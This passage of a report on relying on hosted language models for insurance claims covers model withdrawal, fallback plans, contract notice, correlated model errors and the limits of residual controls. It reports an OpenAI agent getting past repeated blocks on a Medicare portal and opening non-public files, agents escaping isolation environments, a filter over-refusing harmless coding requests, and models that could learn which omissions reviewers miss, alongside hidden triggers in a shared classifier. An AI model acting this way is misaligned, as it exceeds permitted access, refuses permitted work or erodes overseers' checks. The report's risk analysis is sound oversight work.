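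Anthropic's other models stayed available, so many customers could switch to Opus 4.8. IsDown's copy of Anthropic's status log (2026) lists elevated errors on Opus 4.8 just over an hour after the suspension notice. The log gives no cause, and the model had similar errors on other days that month, but a deployer should expect a substitute to be busiest when other customers are switching to it too. An older model from the same provider doesn't help if the deployer can no longer use that provider at all. In March, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which Kahn notes barred defence contractors from using its models for government contracts.

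Fable 5 behaved differently when it returned. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked harmless coding requests more often than before. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. *Fable's Return and Fallout* mentions complaints that the model had become worse. An insurer that had switched to another model would have to treat the restored Fable 5 as a new version and rerun its tests before switching back.

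### The Medicare portal and the provider's notice

A deployer also relies on providers to report problems that only the providers can see. On 18 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching public medicine spending as part of a test. It got past repeated blocks on Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website, and opened non-public files. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the files contained aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

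Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at a public address for security tips. Staff checked that mailbox once a day and found the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September.

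OpenAI emailed the agency 84 days after the intrusion. About 55 days passed before OpenAI is known to have documented the incident, and another 29 before it sent the email. It attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts". A contract requiring notice within a day of discovery could have shortened the delay by about four weeks, but it would not have removed the first eight weeks. The agency was apparently not a customer, so it may have had no contract to invoke.

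If the insurer relied on a notice like this to detect a hijacked assistant, it could lose 20,000 euros a day for 84 days, or 1.68 million euros, so it has to be able to detect and stop a failure without the provider's help. A late notice is still useful if the insurer can check it against its own records, which would have been impossible here if it had deleted its logs after 60 days.

Further delays of this kind are likely. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI puts cases affecting third parties on what it calls a "Slow Track" for publication, partly for security reasons. The Australian prime minister said OpenAI's chief executive had acknowledged that its protocols were not good enough. The agency's mailbox also attracted hoaxes, which made a real warning easier to miss. The insurer should give its provider a telephone number that somebody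 answers at night.

### Notice and cooperation clauses

The insurer needs different notice periods for planned retirements and incidents. A staged release of a replacement takes months, so the insurer should ask for at least six months' notice before the provider retires a version. For incidents, the clause should require a first notice within 24 hours of the provider reasonably suspecting one. If the 24 hours run only from confirmation, the provider can investigate for a month before they begin.

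The first notice can be brief, but later ones should identify the affected versions, dates and requests. The provider should also have to preserve its logs, supply an engineer who can answer questions, and say whether the insurer's data was involved.

No contract clause can guarantee notice of a government order, because the law may, Forrester warns, forbid the provider from giving it. The insurer can ask only for notice as soon as the law allows. Gartner recommends checking how existing contracts treat force majeure, meaning events outside either party's control, because few provide for a government suspension. The maker of the free classifier owes the insurer no notice, but it cannot withdraw a file the insurer already holds.

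### What the rules require

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers most insurers as well as banks. Article 28 requires an exit strategy for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. The insurer must be able to leave the provider without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or harming its service to clients. It must document a comprehensive exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. It must also identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another provider or back in-house.

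Article 30 says the contract must require the provider to help with any incident related to its service, free of charge or at a price agreed in advance. For critical or important functions, the provider must also report any development that could materially affect its ability to deliver, and keep the service running for an adequate transition period while the customer leaves.

Claims handling is very probably an important function for an insurer. If so, the law requires these clauses. That gives the insurer a better argument against a large provider than its bargaining power alone would. But a transition period would not have kept Fable 5 available, because the export order overrode anything Anthropic had promised its customers.

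The 2011 US bank guidance, SR 11-7, advised banks to keep as much knowledge of a vendor's model in-house as possible, in case either side ended the contract or the vendor went out of business. It also called for contingency plans in case the model became unavailable or the vendor could no longer support it. SR 26-2 has replaced SR 11-7 and excludes generative AI, so a bank's fallback plan for a hosted language model would have to come from its general risk management, even if the new guidance repeated the earlier advice.

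Other European rules cover notice of breaches and incidents. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that processes personal data for a customer must tell the customer about a breach "without undue delay" after becoming aware of it. The customer then normally has 72 hours to notify the regulator. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, but this requirement does not entitle their customers to a copy of the report. Neither rule sets a deadline for discovering the problem, and discovery accounted for most of the delay in the Medicare case.

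### Triggers and authority to stop

The insurer's monitoring thresholds already trigger some actions. The fallback plan adds events outside the insurer's own system:

- The model fails to answer for five minutes.
- The provider announces a suspension, a retirement or a security incident.
- A court or government restricts the model's use.
- A supplier reports that its own product has lost a model it depends on.

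The person on duty can stop the service at any hour, without anyone else's approval and without proving that the problem is serious. Both the head of claims and the risk manager must agree to restart it, because a mistaken restart could bring back the original failure.

Before anyone restarts or deletes anything, staff preserve the logs, the model's version identifier, the instructions and settings, and a list of unfinished claims. According to *Suspending Fable 5 access*, a page on an unofficial site, open Fable 5 sessions ended with an error. A similar interruption could leave the insurer with a payment issued but no decision letter, or leave it with two drafts of the same letter.

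The insurer also needs the answers it saved from earlier test runs. After a provider withdraws a hosted model, nobody else can run it, so these answers may be the only basis for comparing it with a substitute.

### A reduced service run by staff

The simplest fallback is for staff to do the work. We assume for simplicity that all 800 daily claims normally go through the assistant. Staff spend about 98 hours a day on approvals, at ten minutes for each of the 560 larger claims and two minutes for each of the 140 small claims beyond the daily cap.

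Suppose a claim takes 20 minutes without a draft. The same staff could decide 300 claims in 100 hours, so the backlog would grow by 500 a day. It would reach 6,000 after 12 working days, the length of the Fable 5 suspension.

A short form for claims of 300 euros or less would help considerably. If staff needed five minutes for each, all 240 would take 20 hours. The remaining 80 hours would be enough for 240 larger claims, starting with urgent ones such as flooded homes. The insurer would decide 480 claims a day, and the backlog after 12 days would be 3,840. Staff would overlook more small errors, but each could cost the insurer at most 300 euros.

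This plan only works if staff can still decide a claim from the documents. After two years of approving drafts, many may be out of practice, and newer staff may never have learned how. The 20 claims a day that staff reassess without seeing the draft give them useful practice, provided the insurer rotates the task among them.

Ordinary software can keep sending claimants standard acknowledgements, which should include a warning to expect a delay. If the connector fails as well, staff can enter payments directly in the payment system.

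### Why a second provider needs its own tests

A second provider lets the insurer continue if the first withdraws its model, goes bankrupt or raises its prices. The 3,000 clean tests of the first model provide little evidence about the second, which may interpret the same instructions differently, return amounts in a different format or refuse to describe a violent burglary. Gartner advises companies to choose a substitute based on the risk of each task rather than rely on the provider's automatic choice.

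The insurer can run its 1,140 test claims through the substitute. Suppose the main model made 23 errors on these claims, and the substitute makes 57 with the same instructions but 34 after engineers adapt them. The 34 errors are below the threshold of 39 at which the insurer would restrict its main model. Staff should still read them, because rejecting a valid claim is worse for a policyholder than getting a date wrong.

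A temporary substitute needs less evidence than a model the insurer uses all year. If none of the 34 errors is serious, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.26% on the serious error rate, or about 25 serious errors in 9,600 claims over 12 working days. Controls that stop 75% of them would let through up to about six, costing roughly 9,000 euros. But the insurer measured that 75% on the first model's drafts, so it should repeat the test by planting errors among the substitute's drafts. Until then, staff should approve every payment the substitute makes.

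The second provider may already supply the model that screens drafts from the first provider's model. If so, that model would be screening its own drafts after the switch, and the insurer would need a different screening model or more review by staff.

Choosing a provider in another country does not remove the political risk. European and Chinese models are also exposed to export controls, according to Forrester. Two American providers can also face restrictions at the same time. In the same month as the Fable 5 order, the US government asked OpenAI to limit its newest model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Only a language model that the insurer downloads and runs itself is safe from being switched off remotely, but it needs suitable hardware and may write worse drafts.

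### When a second provider is not worth the cost

After a 12-day withdrawal, the insurer would have 3,840 overdue claims. Once the model was back, staff could approve them at ten minutes each, which would take 640 hours of overtime and cost about 25,600 euros at 40 euros an hour. If keeping a tested substitute takes 120 hours of work a year, it costs 4,800 euros a year plus small usage charges. Counting only the overtime it avoids, the substitute pays for itself if the insurer expects such a withdrawal at least once every five years or so.

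Nobody can estimate that frequency well, because the June order was, according to Gartner, the first time a government had blocked access to a live model of this kind. The calculation also leaves out the harm to thousands of policyholders who would wait longer for their money, so the insurer should probably keep the substitute.

An insurer with a tenth of the claims, however, would do better to rely on its staff. It would spend only about 2,560 euros on overtime after the same withdrawal, but testing the substitute would cost nearly as much as for the larger insurer. It would recover the cost only if there were almost two long withdrawals a year. A second provider is also a poor investment if the work can safely wait, or if no other model does it well enough. A second provider would also have access to claimants' files.

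### Rehearsing the switch

An organisation learns most from a rehearsal in which it blocks the model's network address and sees what stops working. Forrester recommends an inventory of every workflow tied to a single named model. Blocking the address exposes connections missing from that inventory, such as a nightly report that calls the model under its old name. The test does not cover models used inside suppliers' products, so the insurer also has to ask, for example, which model its document archive uses and what the supplier would do without it.

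The first rehearsal can use a copy of the system. The next should use all the real claims that arrive on a quiet morning, because a substitute that answers ten requests may reject most of 800. Later rehearsals should include a Friday evening and a day when the people who wrote the plan are away. The insurer should also rehearse a failure in which the model still answers but gives worse results, since staff are likely to hesitate longer before stopping it.

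| Measure | How the insurer obtains it | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | From the block to the first alert | 5 minutes |
| Time to stop | From the alert until the assistant has no credentials | 15 minutes |
| Time to switch | From the stop to the first approved draft by the substitute | 1 working day |
| Loss of quality | Errors in the 1,140 test claims, against 23 for the main model | Fewer than 39 |
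| Work without any model | Claims that staff decide in a day | 480 |
| Records | Unfinished claims, out of 20 chosen at random, that staff can reconstruct | 20 |
| Provider's response | Time until a person with technical knowledge replies | 1 hour |

These targets apply only to this example, and a hospital or a payment network would need much shorter times. A fast switch helps little if the substitute's drafts are poor, so the insurer should report the switching time and the loss of quality together. It should also rehearse the return to the main model, when staff may apply the same decision twice.

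Deciding 480 claims on one day does not show that staff could keep up that pace for 12 days. The insurer can at least check whether they still manage it on the second and third days, and arrange temporary help in advance if they do not.

### The insurer's first day without the hosted model

Suppose the hosted model stops answering at eight o'clock on a Monday morning, without notice.

| Time | Who acts | Action |
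|---|---|---|
| 08:05 | Claims application | Stops sending files to the model, moves open claims to the staff queue and alerts the person on duty |
| 08:15 | Person on duty | Rules out a fault in the insurer's own network, revokes the assistant's credentials and calls the head of claims |
| 08:30 | Engineers | Preserve the logs, version identifier and settings, and list every unfinished claim |
| 09:00 | Head of claims | Starts the reduced service, with urgent claims first and the short form for small ones |
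| 09:15 | Risk manager | Calls the provider to ask about the cause, the likely duration and any effect on the insurer's data |
| 10:00 | Engineers | Run the 1,140 test claims through the substitute and check that it can handle a full day's volume |
| 14:00 | Head of claims and risk manager | If there are fewer than 39 errors and none is serious, let the substitute draft 40 claims, with staff approving every payment; otherwise continue by hand |
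| 16:00 | Risk manager | Checks whether the insurer has to notify a regulator or any policyholders |
| 17:00 | Head of claims | Counts the backlog, arranges overtime if it exceeds 320 claims, and decides whether the substitute may draft more the next day |
| If the model returns | Engineers | Keep it disconnected until it has passed the same tests |

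## When residual controls are not enough

The insurer now has limits, a daily cap, monitoring and a fallback plan, but it still doesn't know how its language model works. The argument for going ahead anyway rests on six premises:

1. Somebody can observe a failure.
2. Somebody can stop it before it does serious harm.
3. The deployer can limit the maximum loss.
4. The controls fail independently of one another.
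5. Review keeps pace with use.
6. The component does not outgrow its limits.

If all six conditions are true, the deployer can limit its losses to a known amount without understanding the component. Each condition is false for some uses, even within one insurance company.

### Observing the failure

The payment system recognises a payment above the limit at once, so the first premise holds for that kind of failure. The premise is much weaker for discrimination, as Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) show in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, a study of AI in hiring. A program that reads CVs may treat all applicants alike when tested alone, yet contribute to discrimination once an employer combines it with another vendor's ranking program and the employer's own cut-off score. They argue that no single party can see enough to audit the whole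 system, even if all the parties cooperate.

A deployer can measure results without knowing their cause. An employer can compare how often it invites different groups to interview, and the insurer's staff already reassess 20 random claims a day. Neumann and Singh agree that outcomes are visible at this level, but the deployer may still not know which component to fix.

Random sampling is also slow. Suppose one group of policyholders files 5% of claims, and the model makes errors on 4% of their claims but only 2% of everyone else's. The insurer would need to reassess about 770 of the group's claims to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Its random sample includes about 250 of them a year, so reaching that number would take three years. If the insurer already suspected a problem, staff could reassess only this group's claims and finish in about two months. The premise therefore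 holds fairly well for biases the deployer thinks to look for.

### Stopping it in time

The second premise requires the deployer to detect and stop a failure before the harm becomes irreversible. The overnight hold does this for the insurer's small payments.

OpenAI faced this problem as a customer in November 2025, when it was using Mixpanel, a company that analyses how people use websites. *Fortress and Gatekeeper* (Chen and Anwar, 2026) reconstructs the case. On 8 November, Mixpanel detected an attack that used text messages to trick its staff. The next day it learned that the attacker had exported customer data, but it did not give OpenAI the affected dataset until 25 November, 16 days later. OpenAI then stopped using Mixpanel, but doing so could not recover the data. On 19 December, OpenAI corrected its first notice to say that the breach had also affected some ChatGPT users.

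A deployer can prepare for this by sending its suppliers less data. The breach exposed names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no chats or passwords, which limited the damage. Chen and Anwar point out that such details can still make a fraudulent email more convincing, such as one that mentions the breach and asks the recipient to replace a security key.

### Limiting the maximum loss

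A bank account with no overdraft limits what the assistant can pay out, whatever goes wrong inside the assistant. The limit works here because the insurer controls how much money is in the account.

The cap does not limit losses from claims the insurer should have paid. If the model leaves out important facts and staff therefore reject ten valid fire claims of 200,000 euros each, policyholders lose 2 million euros, which the insurer's accounts would show as a saving.

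The insurer could reply that it can reopen those claims and pay them with interest. This works if the policyholders complain and can wait for the money, but it doesn't work for a patient who has had the wrong operation. A deployer can't cap its loss unless it can measure it, or repair the harm unless money is adequate compensation.

### When controls fail together

Suppose the insurer has three controls that each miss 10% of failures. If the misses are independent, 0.1% of failures (10% × 10% × 10%) get past all three.

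A common-cause failure occurs when one cause defeats several controls at once. Suppose three controls each miss 10% of failures, and a tenth of each control's misses come from the same cause. That cause lets 1% of failures (10% × 10%) past all three controls. The other misses are independent, at about 9% for each control, and let through another 0.07% (0.09³). Together the controls miss about 1.1% of failures, over ten times the 0.1% they would miss if all their misses were independent.

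For *n* controls that each miss a share *q* of failures, with a share *s* of those misses due to a common cause, the calculation is approximately:

*combined miss rate = sq + [(1 − s)q]ⁿ*

| Controls | Missed if independent | Missed with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Three controls, each missing 10%; a tenth of misses shared | 0.10% | 1.07% |
| A fourth control of the same kind | 0.01% | 1.01% |
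| Three controls, each missing 5%; a tenth of misses shared | 0.01% | 0.51% |
| Three controls, each missing 10%; a twentieth of misses shared | 0.10% | 0.59% |

A fourth control barely helps if whatever defeats the other three also defeats it. The insurer would do better to improve its existing controls or make them less alike.

The difference is tolerable for ordinary errors. With three such controls, about two of the insurer's 200 serious errors a year would get through, instead of one every five years. An attacker is more dangerous because he can look for the shared cause and use it every time.

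Suppose the three controls are a screening model, a second model that calculates the payment, and a staff member. All three rely on the claimant's invoice, so a good forgery could get past all of them. The payment cap does not depend on the invoice, so it is much more independent of the staff member's check. But the cap and the check could still fail together if an attacker could use one stolen administrator's password to raise the cap and approve payments.

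The insurer can ask what single event would defeat both controls in each pair. It can also plant 100 errors and record which controls miss each one. If the controls failed independently, two or more errors would get past all three in only about one exercise in 200, so two such misses would be strong evidence that the controls share a cause of failure.

### Models that make the same mistakes

An organisation can try to make its controls less alike by using a language model from another provider as a check. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how much models differ. They used answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and from 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. They also had 20 models rate how well the CV matched the job description in 1,800 pairs.

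Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On HELM, the models did so 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers allowed for company and design. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between them. An insurer that bought both could mistakenly believe their answers were independent.

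Shared errors do not prove that models have a common origin, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. The insurer cares less about the cause than the effect, since the second model misses the error either way.

More recent work finds the same problem in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two answers was better. The three judges GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time on one dataset. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means they always err together. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. To express this as a number of independent judges, Hossain and colleagues use:

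*effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]*

With *n* = 3 judges and a correlation *ρ* of 0.56, the result is 1.4. This measures how much independent evidence the judges provide and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

Because of the same correlation, a second check may add little. If two checks each miss a share *q* of errors, and their misses have correlation *ρ*, the share missed by both is *q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*). With a 10% miss rate and a correlation of 0.56, that is about 6%, compared with 1% if the checks were independent. The insurer would pay for a second model and still miss more than half of what the first one missed. These figures come from judging answers, not insurance claims, and Hossain and colleagues caution against applying them to very different models or tasks.

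They found a much weaker correlation, 0.07 on average, between the errors of the most capable models and those of smaller open ones. The smaller models were wrong on about 34% of pairs, against 11% for the capable ones. Even so, a capable model and a smaller one would both be wrong slightly less often (about 4.8% of pairs) than two capable models from different providers with a correlation of 0.42 (about 5.3%). But the smaller model would also reject many correct answers, giving the insurer more false alarms.

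A low measured correlation does not prove safety either. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues reversed the correct answers on cases where a vulnerable group of judges already tended to choose the other answer. The correlation among the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, even though the majority had become less reliable.

Several studies suggest that taking a vote does not solve the problem:

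- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.
- In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model provided about as much independent evidence as 1.4 forecasters and predicted no better than a single copy.
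- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between different models' forecasting errors. It puts the value of three models at about 1.3 independent ones, though the formula above gives 1.2.

Human forecasters in the last study remained much more accurate than the best model, but the paper warns that they may lose their independence as they consult AI more. This is another reason for the insurer's staff to reassess some claims without seeing a draft. A second language model can still be a useful check, as long as the insurer does not multiply the two models' miss rates as if their misses were unrelated.

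### Keeping review in pace with use

Motor and property claims arrive at a fairly steady rate, so the insurer can work out how many reviewers it needs. At 800 claims a day, approvals take about 98 hours.

Now suppose the insurer takes over a competitor and handles 2,000 claims a day with the same reviewers. If the small claims still get two minutes each, the larger ones get only about three and a half minutes instead of ten. The rules haven't changed, and a person still approves every larger payment, but that approval is a weaker check than it was when the head of claims accepted the risk.

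Random sampling is a partial answer. A sample of 5,000 claims estimates the error rate about equally well whether the insurer handles 200,000 claims a year or 2 million, so the sample does not have to grow with volume. However, at the same error rate, the larger volume contains ten times as many errors, and the sample catches only about the same number of them. It is safer to let the assistant handle only as many claims as staff can properly review and leave the rest in a queue, although the insurer then loses part of the saving it expected from growth.

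Certificates and audits also lose value as the supplier's behaviour and working conditions change, which Chen and Anwar call assurance decay. A yearly certificate can describe Mixpanel's security controls on the day of the audit, but it cannot establish whether an employee will fall for a fraudulent text message eight months later. They propose repeating reviews after significant events and checking the most critical suppliers more often, though the deployer still depends on the supplier for much of the evidence.

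### A component that outgrows its limits

The downloaded classifier is a fixed file with no tools or internet access. It will have the same abilities next year, so the sixth premise holds for it.

The hosted language model is less predictable. Developers and testing institutes broadly report that newer models can complete longer and more complicated tasks with less help. A new version may therefore be able to do more with the same permissions, as OpenAI's agents did when they got out of environments meant to isolate them. A model can also become more capable without new weights. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, cites an argument by Goemans and colleagues that progress increasingly comes from giving a model more computing time per answer, better software around it and access to other resources. The insurer could make an unchanged model more capable by connecting it to a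 new database.

The best defence is a limit that holds however capable the model becomes, such as the bank account with no overdraft. Human approval is more vulnerable, because a more capable model could write more persuasive drafts and learn which omissions reviewers fail to notice. The insurer can repeat its planted-error tests with each new version, but someone other than its usual testers would need to design errors as subtle as those the new model might produce. The insurer also needs the provider to report new abilities that the insurer's own tests would not reveal.

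### Many firms, one hidden flaw

All six premises concern a single deployer. Suppose 500 firms use the same free classifier, and each has capped its loss at 60,000 euros. If an attacker uses a hidden trigger against all of them, the total loss could reach 30 million euros. Each firm may have been reasonable to accept its own risk, but nobody accepted the combined risk.

The expected loss does not reflect this difference. If each firm had an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, about five would fail and lose 300,000 euros between them. With one shared flaw and a 1% chance that someone exploits it, the expected loss is still 300,000 euros a year, but it comes as a 30-million-euro loss once a century on average. All the firms would then need the same investigators, substitute models and insurance payouts in the same week. Hopkins and Klyman (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation,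 & Prevention*, add that AI supply chains lack the separable parts and spare capacity that make a failure easy to find, isolate and correct.

A shared flaw can also lead every organisation to reject the same person. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that used language models to choose the top quarter of applicants for interview. When 20 firms used different language models, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently at random. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates for every job, since the firms in each simulated market used the same job description.

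Using the same model can also have benefits. When Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which each firm hired one person, applicants who found jobs were more likely to get one they preferred if all firms used the same model. The strongest applicants received several offers and could choose. This benefit to successful applicants does not make a shared security flaw less dangerous.

Losses can also pass through several firms. Chen and Anwar use the term "transitive residual loss" for a loss that an organisation bears but that was caused by a supplier further down the chain, whose systems it did not control. When an intruder entered Mixpanel's systems, OpenAI had to investigate and warn its users, and the breach also affected other Mixpanel customers, including CoinTracker. Their theory rests on this one case, which involved names and account details rather than a faulty model. The theory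 still describes the insurer's position well, since a claimant will blame the insurer for a leak at the company that hosts its model.

### Why the provider may do less

If deployers absorb the losses, the provider has less reason to prevent them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) bases this argument on the economics of accident law. When several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that bears none of the loss is likely to do too little to prevent it. The insurer's caps and staff reviews could therefore make it easier for the provider to neglect prevention.

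Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a related problem in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. A provider first raises a product's safety, and then a specialist firm adapts the product and may raise its safety further. The two firms share the revenue, which increases with safety. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either firm or both.

In the simplest version of their model, a safety rule can backfire. Suppose each firm earns 1 for every unit of final safety and pays half the square of the amount it adds. Without a rule, each adds 1 unit, for a total of 2. If a rule requires only the deployer to bring final safety to 1.6, the provider can add nothing and leave the deployer to supply all 1.6 units, so the total is lower than it was without the rule.

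| Minimum safety level | Provider adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Provider's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Deployer must reach 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.32 |
| Provider must reach 1.2, deployer 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.68 | 1.68 |

The weak rule makes the product less safe, yet the provider earns more. Suitable duties on both firms make the product safer and leave both firms better off, because each can rely on the other to do its share. The numbers are illustrative and are calculated with fixed revenue shares, whereas Laufer and colleagues also let the firms bargain over those shares.

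Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider with several competing customers, and assumes that accidents become rarer as the firms collect more safety data, following patterns seen in machine learning. In this model, a minimum standard for either the provider or its customers increases investment in safety, and weak standards do not backfire. A strict standard, however, reduces profits and could drive the provider out of the market. Even without legal liability, the provider gains something from safety because customers will pay more for a safer model, but it may invest too little because it does not receive the full benefit.

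Both models are theoretical, and Tsoy's covers minor errors rather than catastrophes. The insurer cannot use either to estimate how much its own controls reduce its provider's effort, but both give it a reason to keep asking for better evidence after installing the controls. Insurers that asked together would have more influence than one asking alone.

The law could also put more of the cost on providers. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, to makers of defective components and software. The paper suggests assigning liability for each layer of an AI system to whoever controls it. This would suit the insurer when a fault clearly came from the model's weights, but it would be harder to apply when several components together caused the failure.

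### Who should have the final say

If deployers bear the consequences, they might reasonably want the authority to decide. Wang argues that the organisation that authorises an AI system's action and answers for its results should have the final say over that action, rather than the companies that develop the most capable models.

One of Wang's examples is an agent asked to send documents to an outside law firm. The provider can train the model to refuse obviously dangerous requests, but it doesn't know whether the client has approved this law firm or whether the destination account belongs to the firm, which the deployer can find out. A single company may also use several providers, none of which sees the whole transaction, so Wang wants each important action to carry its own record of who approved it, what happened and what evidence remains. He also worries about giving more power to a few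 providers while they are disclosing less.

Wang accepts that providers may be the first to see dangerous abilities, and would leave decisions about releasing such models to them and other upstream authorities. The deployer would decide whether a particular payment or message may go ahead. Where both kinds of risk are serious, the upstream authority and the deployer would both have to agree. Wang also considers the objection that many deployers are careless or cannot see a model's hidden faults. He replies that providers should supply minimum safeguards and better warnings, but that these cannot replace the deployer's knowledge of its own contracts and customers.

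Wang's comparison is not entirely neutral. He scores the two arrangements on six criteria and rates deployers higher on all except the ability to see dangers in the most capable models. Several criteria, such as records that work across different systems, describe strengths of a design he proposed, and he acknowledges that this may bias him. He also cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of technology chiefs were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. That finding could equally justify giving them more authority or imposing more duties on providers.

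Some of the best evidence for placing duties on providers comes from hiring. New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires employers to arrange yearly bias audits but places no duties on vendors, which can cite trade secrets and refuse to take part. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research in which only 5% of employers had posted the required reports. They want vendors to disclose their approach to fairness, and auditors to examine the complete system as the employer uses it. Reed and colleagues found a gap between firms' responsibility for AI and their knowledge of its risks, which supports the same demands.

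Stronger provider duties would not be enough by themselves, because a vendor cannot test a cut-off score that the employer chooses later.

Wang's division of authority makes sense for the insurer, which should decide whether to pay a claim and should not have to judge whether a model could help build a weapon. But the insurer needs information to use that authority well. Wang says providers should disclose more. Giving deployers the final say does not compel providers to do so, but a legal duty or an audit requirement could. Lawmakers should not treat a deployer's authority to block an action as proof that it could have foreseen every hidden fault.

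### A test for refusing a deployment

A deployer can turn the six premises into questions about the worst failure that the component's access allows. If every answer is yes, residual controls may be enough. If any answer is no, the deployer should first try to restrict the component's use until the answer is yes.

Sometimes the necessary restriction would defeat the purpose of the system. In that case, before going ahead, the deployer should demand evidence from the provider that settles the particular question at issue. For example, a certificate for secure data storage does not show whether a model treats children safely. If the provider will not supply the evidence, or no available method could produce it, the deployer should refuse the use.

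The table applies this test to three uses. Staff send the letters, the assistant pays small claims under the daily cap, and the medical system chooses a treatment without a clinician's approval.

| Question | Drafting letters | Paying small claims | Deciding medical treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can somebody observe a failure? | Usually, by checking the letter against the file | Overpayments, yes; underpayments only through sampling | Often not, because the illness itself may explain a bad result |
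| Can somebody stop it in time? | Yes, until a staff member sends the letter | Yes, during the overnight hold | Not after surgery or a fast-acting drug |
| Is the maximum loss limited? | Mostly, by the number and type of letters | For overpayments, 60,000 euros over three days | No, because a patient may die |
| Do the controls fail independently? | Partly; staff can consult the original documents | Mostly; the account balance does not depend on the model | Doubtful, if every check reads the same medical record |
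| Can review keep pace? | Yes, if the insurer limits the number of drafts | Yes, with the cap and regular samples | Only if a clinician examines each case, which changes the use |
| Will the limits hold for a more capable model? | Sending limits will; reviewers may be easier to mislead | The account limit will | Unknown |
| Decision | Go ahead | Go ahead, with separate tests for underpayment | Refuse |

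Using the AI to draft letters passes the test only because staff read the drafts before sending them. A letter that gives the wrong deadline for an appeal could cause a policyholder to lose a valid claim, so ordinary software should insert deadlines and amounts. If staff begin sending drafts unread, the insurer has in effect changed how it uses the AI and must apply the test again.

The risk of overpayment is acceptable when the assistant handles small claims, because the insurer can tolerate a few wrong payments of up to 300 euros. The risk of underpayment is not necessarily acceptable, because the assistant may pay some groups too little. If the insurer cannot test for this, it should let the assistant pay claims only in full and have staff review every proposed reduction.

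Residual controls are not enough for the medical system because its mistakes may be hard to recognise and impossible to undo. A hospital could instead let the model suggest treatments to a clinician who examines the patient first and makes the decision. Before allowing even that, the hospital should demand trials of the exact version on patients like its own, results for different patient groups, a commitment not to change the version without notice, and an independent check of the provider's claims.

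Doctors prescribe some medicines without fully understanding how they work, but there are reasons to demand more from software. A patient who takes an approved medicine receives the same substance that researchers tested, whereas a provider can replace a hosted model overnight. Good trials could show that the model makes fewer ordinary mistakes than doctors, but they could not rule out a hidden trigger.

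Whether to use a model also depends on the alternative. A remote clinic without a doctor might save lives by using a model that is sometimes wrong, especially if the patient would otherwise receive no treatment. A city hospital with a doctor in the next room cannot justify using the model on those grounds. The clinic could let the model recommend urgent transport or a low-risk medicine that a nurse is trained to give, and have a doctor review the more dangerous decisions by telephone. If no doctor can be reached and the patient will probably die without treatment, refusing to use the model may be the greater risk.
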